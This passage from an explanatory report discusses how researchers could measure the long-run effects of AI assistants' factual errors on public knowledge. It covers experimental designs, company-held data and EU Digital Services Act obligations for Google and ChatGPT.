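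The pollution analogy has limits, as Parikh and colleagues acknowledge. Breathing in less soot is almost always better, but using an assistant less may not be. Moderate use could make people better informed and heavy use worse informed, in which case a study that looked for a straight-line relationship might find nothing.

### How few studies have measured impact

Researchers have written about the possible harms of generative AI far more than they have measured them. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on generative AI's harms to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory experiments on a narrow range of topics. Most tested whether people could tell AI content from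 human content, or thought they could.

Those numbers would be higher today, because the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion and the field experiment with readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung appeared after the review ended. But neither experiment measured accidental errors, and the gap that Lai and colleagues identified in research on everyday settings remains large.

A workshop with 16 investigators and researchers also produced four questions for anyone trying to measure such effects. How will researchers detect that AI produced something? What is the baseline? Is the system controlled, like a hospital or a court, or sprawling, like a democracy? What else could have caused the change?

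AI-written text is easy to detect when an assistant answers a question, because the screen shows that an AI wrote it, but hard to detect once someone has copied it into an article. Finding a baseline for comparison is a more serious problem. Few people tested the public's knowledge of everyday facts before assistants became common, and finding a group without AI answers is getting harder. In a pilot of their experiment on checking answers, Yazan and colleagues sent participants to a version of DuckDuckGo without AI summaries, but participants abandoned it for Google. The researchers switched to a Google tab that leaves out the summaries, and kept watching for changes because Google often altered its AI features.

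Lai and colleagues suggest starting with narrow questions, because trust in democracy has too many causes for a study to isolate the effect of AI. Researchers could survey people who had planned to vote, ask what information they consulted and find out whether it led them to the right place. Such a survey in the Michigan district where Claude gave registration deadlines that were too late might show how many people relied on them and failed to register. It would measure exposure, uptake and severity at once, though only for one error. It would also depend on people remembering where they got a date.

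In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that seek out knowledge independently and shape the information other people find. They call measuring a society's "collective epistemic health" an open problem, and warn that a loss of thinking skills could take years to appear, by which time the technology would have changed. They propose following users over time, analysing real-world data and running simulations before a system is released. A simulation could fill a social network with AI agents and test whether they notice an attempt to delete evidence of a historical event and repair the damage.

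Simulations cost little and can't hurt anyone, but their results are reliable only if the simulated people behave like real ones. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, patients simulated by a language model did better than real people, so a simulation would have overstated how helpful the assistants were.

### Designs for measuring long-run effects

No single kind of study can estimate every part of the equation.

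| Design | What it could detect | Main source of bias | Closest work so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the same people knowledge questions repeatedly | Slow changes in what people know | Users differ from non-users | Surveys of AI use without knowledge tests |
| Randomly encouraging people to use or avoid assistants | Effects of regular use | Taking part may change how carefully people check | Two weeks with AI Overviews hidden, measuring clicks |
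| Comparing periods before and after a launch, update or outage | Effects on whole populations | Other events at the same time | Zhang and Cui's study of Reddit |
| Tracing a known error through later texts | Copying and persistence | Misses errors that nobody noticed | Counts of invented citations |
| Weighting audits by real queries | The error rate users actually meet | Unrepresentative samples of queries | Voting questions taken from autocomplete |

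A panel that answers the same questions every few months, which seems the most natural way to look for a slow decline, would easily miss scattered errors. Suppose regular users see three wrong summaries a month and believe half of them, which gives them 18 false beliefs a year. If those beliefs are spread evenly over 10,000 facts people might look up, they would lower users' average score on a fixed test by at most 0.18 percentage points. If people's scores typically vary by 15 points, comparing 5,000 users with 5,000 non-users would have a sampling error of 0.3 points. Comparing each person's earlier and later scores would reduce the sampling error, but taking the first test might prompt people to look up the answers.

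A panel would work better for an error that assistants give to everyone, if the researchers happened to ask about it. They could also base the questions on what each participant had searched for. With participants' consent, software could save a sample of their searches and the answers they saw, and a survey a month later could test what they remembered. This would directly measure how many wrong answers people saw and still believed.

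### Experiments in everyday use

Randomly assigning who gets AI answers solves the problem that users differ from non-users. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 people installed a browser extension in early 2026. For two weeks, some saw Google's normal results and others saw the same results with any AI Overview removed. When an overview appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 percent and increased searches with no clicks by 34.5 percent. The experiment's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, also describes a planned third group that would see a more AI-centred interface.

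*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same pattern as Pew's browsing data, with clicks on results about 47 percent less common when an overview appeared, but warns that observational data can't show cause. The experiment found a 40 percent reduction, which suggests that overviews caused most of the difference, although the two studies covered different people and years.

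The extension experiment measured what people clicked but not what they learned. A similar experiment that tested participants on the topics they had searched for could estimate how many more or fewer false beliefs people hold than they would without AI Overviews. That would test the careless speech argument better than most of the existing evidence does.

Newspapers can run randomised experiments on their own sites. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses one by The Washington Post with 37,561 readers who searched its website in October and early November 2024. The newspaper randomly selected 10,922 of them to see an AI answer, citing up to five of its articles, above the usual results. The two groups' behaviour before the first search differed slightly, but by more than chance would explain. Adjusting for this made little difference to the results. The experiment shows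 that large randomised comparisons are practical, but the study measured which news people went on to read, not whether they were better informed.

Keeping people away from assistants for months is harder than hiding a summary for two weeks. Researchers could instead encourage a random half of participants to use an assistant for factual questions and leave the others alone. Suppose the encouragement raises regular use from 40 to 60 percent. Only one in five of the encouraged people has changed their behaviour, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on those people would appear as a difference of 0.02 between the groups. Detecting that difference with 80 percent probability would take about 78,000 participants, compared with about 3,100 if everyone did as they were asked.

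Researchers can measure the effect of having an assistant by randomly assigning who gets one, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the assistant's errors. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that a chatbot conversation depends on both sides. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll provokes it, so they have very different conversations. Similarly, people who ask obscure questions will receive more wrong answers. If they later know more or less than other users, the cause may be the kind of people they are rather than the errors. To measure the effect of an error, researchers would have to decide at random who receives one, and planting false medical or voting advice in someone's everyday assistant would be unethical.

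### Launches, updates and traceable errors

Companies sometimes create useful comparisons unintentionally by launching a product at different times in different countries. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google launched AI Overviews in France only on 22 July 2026. They were already in use in Italy by April. Researchers who had tested knowledge in both countries before and after July could compare the changes. If the share of correct answers rose by one point in France and two in Italy, the launch would appear to have reduced the French gain by one point. This assumes that the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and an election or a health scare in one of them could easily make that false. The comparison also requires a test from before the launch, which nobody can run now.

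Withdrawing a feature could be just as informative. Şimşek notes that Apple reportedly suspended its AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025, after the BBC complained about false notifications carrying its name. If a survey had already been following phone owners, it could have shown whether iPhone owners' trust in the BBC recovered relative to that of other owners. Outages are less useful because most last only hours and people can wait or switch to another assistant. Model updates are more frequent, but they may change an assistant's tone and choice of sources as well as its accuracy, so it would be hard to tell which change mattered.

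Researchers could trace a single error through later texts without measuring anyone's beliefs. This works best with a falsehood so distinctive that two people are unlikely to invent it independently. One example is the hot-dog-eating championship that Thomas Germain made up, which is also harmless enough to plant deliberately. A wrong opening year for a museum would be unsuitable because writers could get it from an older website. Researchers would record when the error first appeared, who repeated it and how long it lasted after a correction. They would miss paraphrases and private conversations, and distinctive falsehoods may spread differently from dull ones. Counts of invented citations are similar but don't track later copying.

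A simpler problem is that an audit may not ask questions in the same proportions as users do. Weighting its results by real queries would fix this. Suppose half of an audit's questions are about popular subjects, where 3 percent of answers are wrong, and half are about obscure ones, where 15 percent are. The audit's error rate is 9 percent. If popular subjects make up 95 percent of actual questions, only 3.6 percent of the answers users get are wrong. Grossman and colleagues used a public sample of real searches but did not grade the answers, while the auditors of voting information graded answers but did not know how often people asked each question. Combining the two approaches would mostly require better data on what people ask.

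### What only the companies know

Google and OpenAI can see which questions people ask, how many people ask them and which model version answered. They may also be able to see what users clicked or asked next. Outsiders can test an assistant, but they can't recover the answer that a particular user saw in the past.

Search companies can also run experiments on their own users. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a method for judging whether people who leave an AI search page without clicking have found what they wanted. The method is trained on complete search sessions assessed by human reviewers, and the researchers checked it against 12 randomised experiments. A company with such a system could test whether a more cautious assistant leads people to search more or open more sources. However, someone satisfied with a wrong answer may behave exactly like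 someone satisfied with a right one. Even complete access to companies' records would not reveal what people believe, because the records show only behaviour.

Parikh and colleagues point out that drug companies must monitor their products after they go on sale, whereas AI companies control most of the data that outsiders would need to study AI products. They propose mandatory data sharing, independent audits and registries of AI exposure, with protection for users' privacy. Privacy is an obstacle to sharing data because people tell assistants about illnesses, debts and family disputes, and a long series of questions can identify someone even without a name.

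Google already has to share some search data with competitors in Europe. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records for five years under the EU's Digital Markets Act, at prices based on cost. Google had wanted to remove more than 90 percent of unique queries. Records like these could help researchers weight an audit, but the law provides them to companies, to increase competition.

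### What EU law requires

A different law, the Digital Services Act, does require some companies to assess their effects on public debate. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks", including negative effects on civic discourse, elections and media pluralism. They must then take steps to reduce the risks they find. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 6 percent of global revenue.

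Google Search and Bing were the only designated search engines until 31 August 2026, when the Commission added ChatGPT. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that this was the Commission's first designation of an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. As of early December 2026, Google and Microsoft must therefore assess their search engines' effects on civic discourse, and OpenAI will soon have to do the same for ChatGPT. Providers of standalone chatbots that the Commission has not designated have no such duty.

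It is less clear how much of each product the duty covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, although it often answers without searching the web, and that its 159.1 million search users are only some of its users in the EU. They argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not decided whether it does. If it decides that ordinary chat does not count, OpenAI might have to examine answers with links but not those that come only from the model, which readers find harder to check.

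The case for including AI Overviews is stronger because they are part of a designated search engine. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reports the Commission's view that large AI models could fall under the Act if a company built them into a designated service. In April 2026, Italy's communications regulator still had to ask the Commission for a formal assessment of AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026). The regulator was acting on a complaint from newspaper publishers and was concerned about harm to publishers and media pluralism, not wrong answers.

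The Act also doesn't prescribe a way to measure effects on civic discourse. A company could presumably report its accuracy tests and warning labels without estimating how many people believed an error, or whether they would have been better informed by another source. Independent auditors must review compliance, but they would have no agreed measure of public knowledge to check the company's claims against.

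Outside researchers can use Article 40 to investigate for themselves. According to *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, researchers who want internal data apply to a national regulator, which vets the request and passes it to the company. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, made one of the first requests, in the week the access rules took effect. It requested data from Google on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. Researchers studying errors could similarly request a random sample of factual questions, the answers people saw and the number of people who saw them.

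Article 40 also gives a wider group of researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. This right is useful for studying social networks, where posts and view counts are often public, but much less useful for studying ChatGPT, because most of its answers appear only in private conversations.
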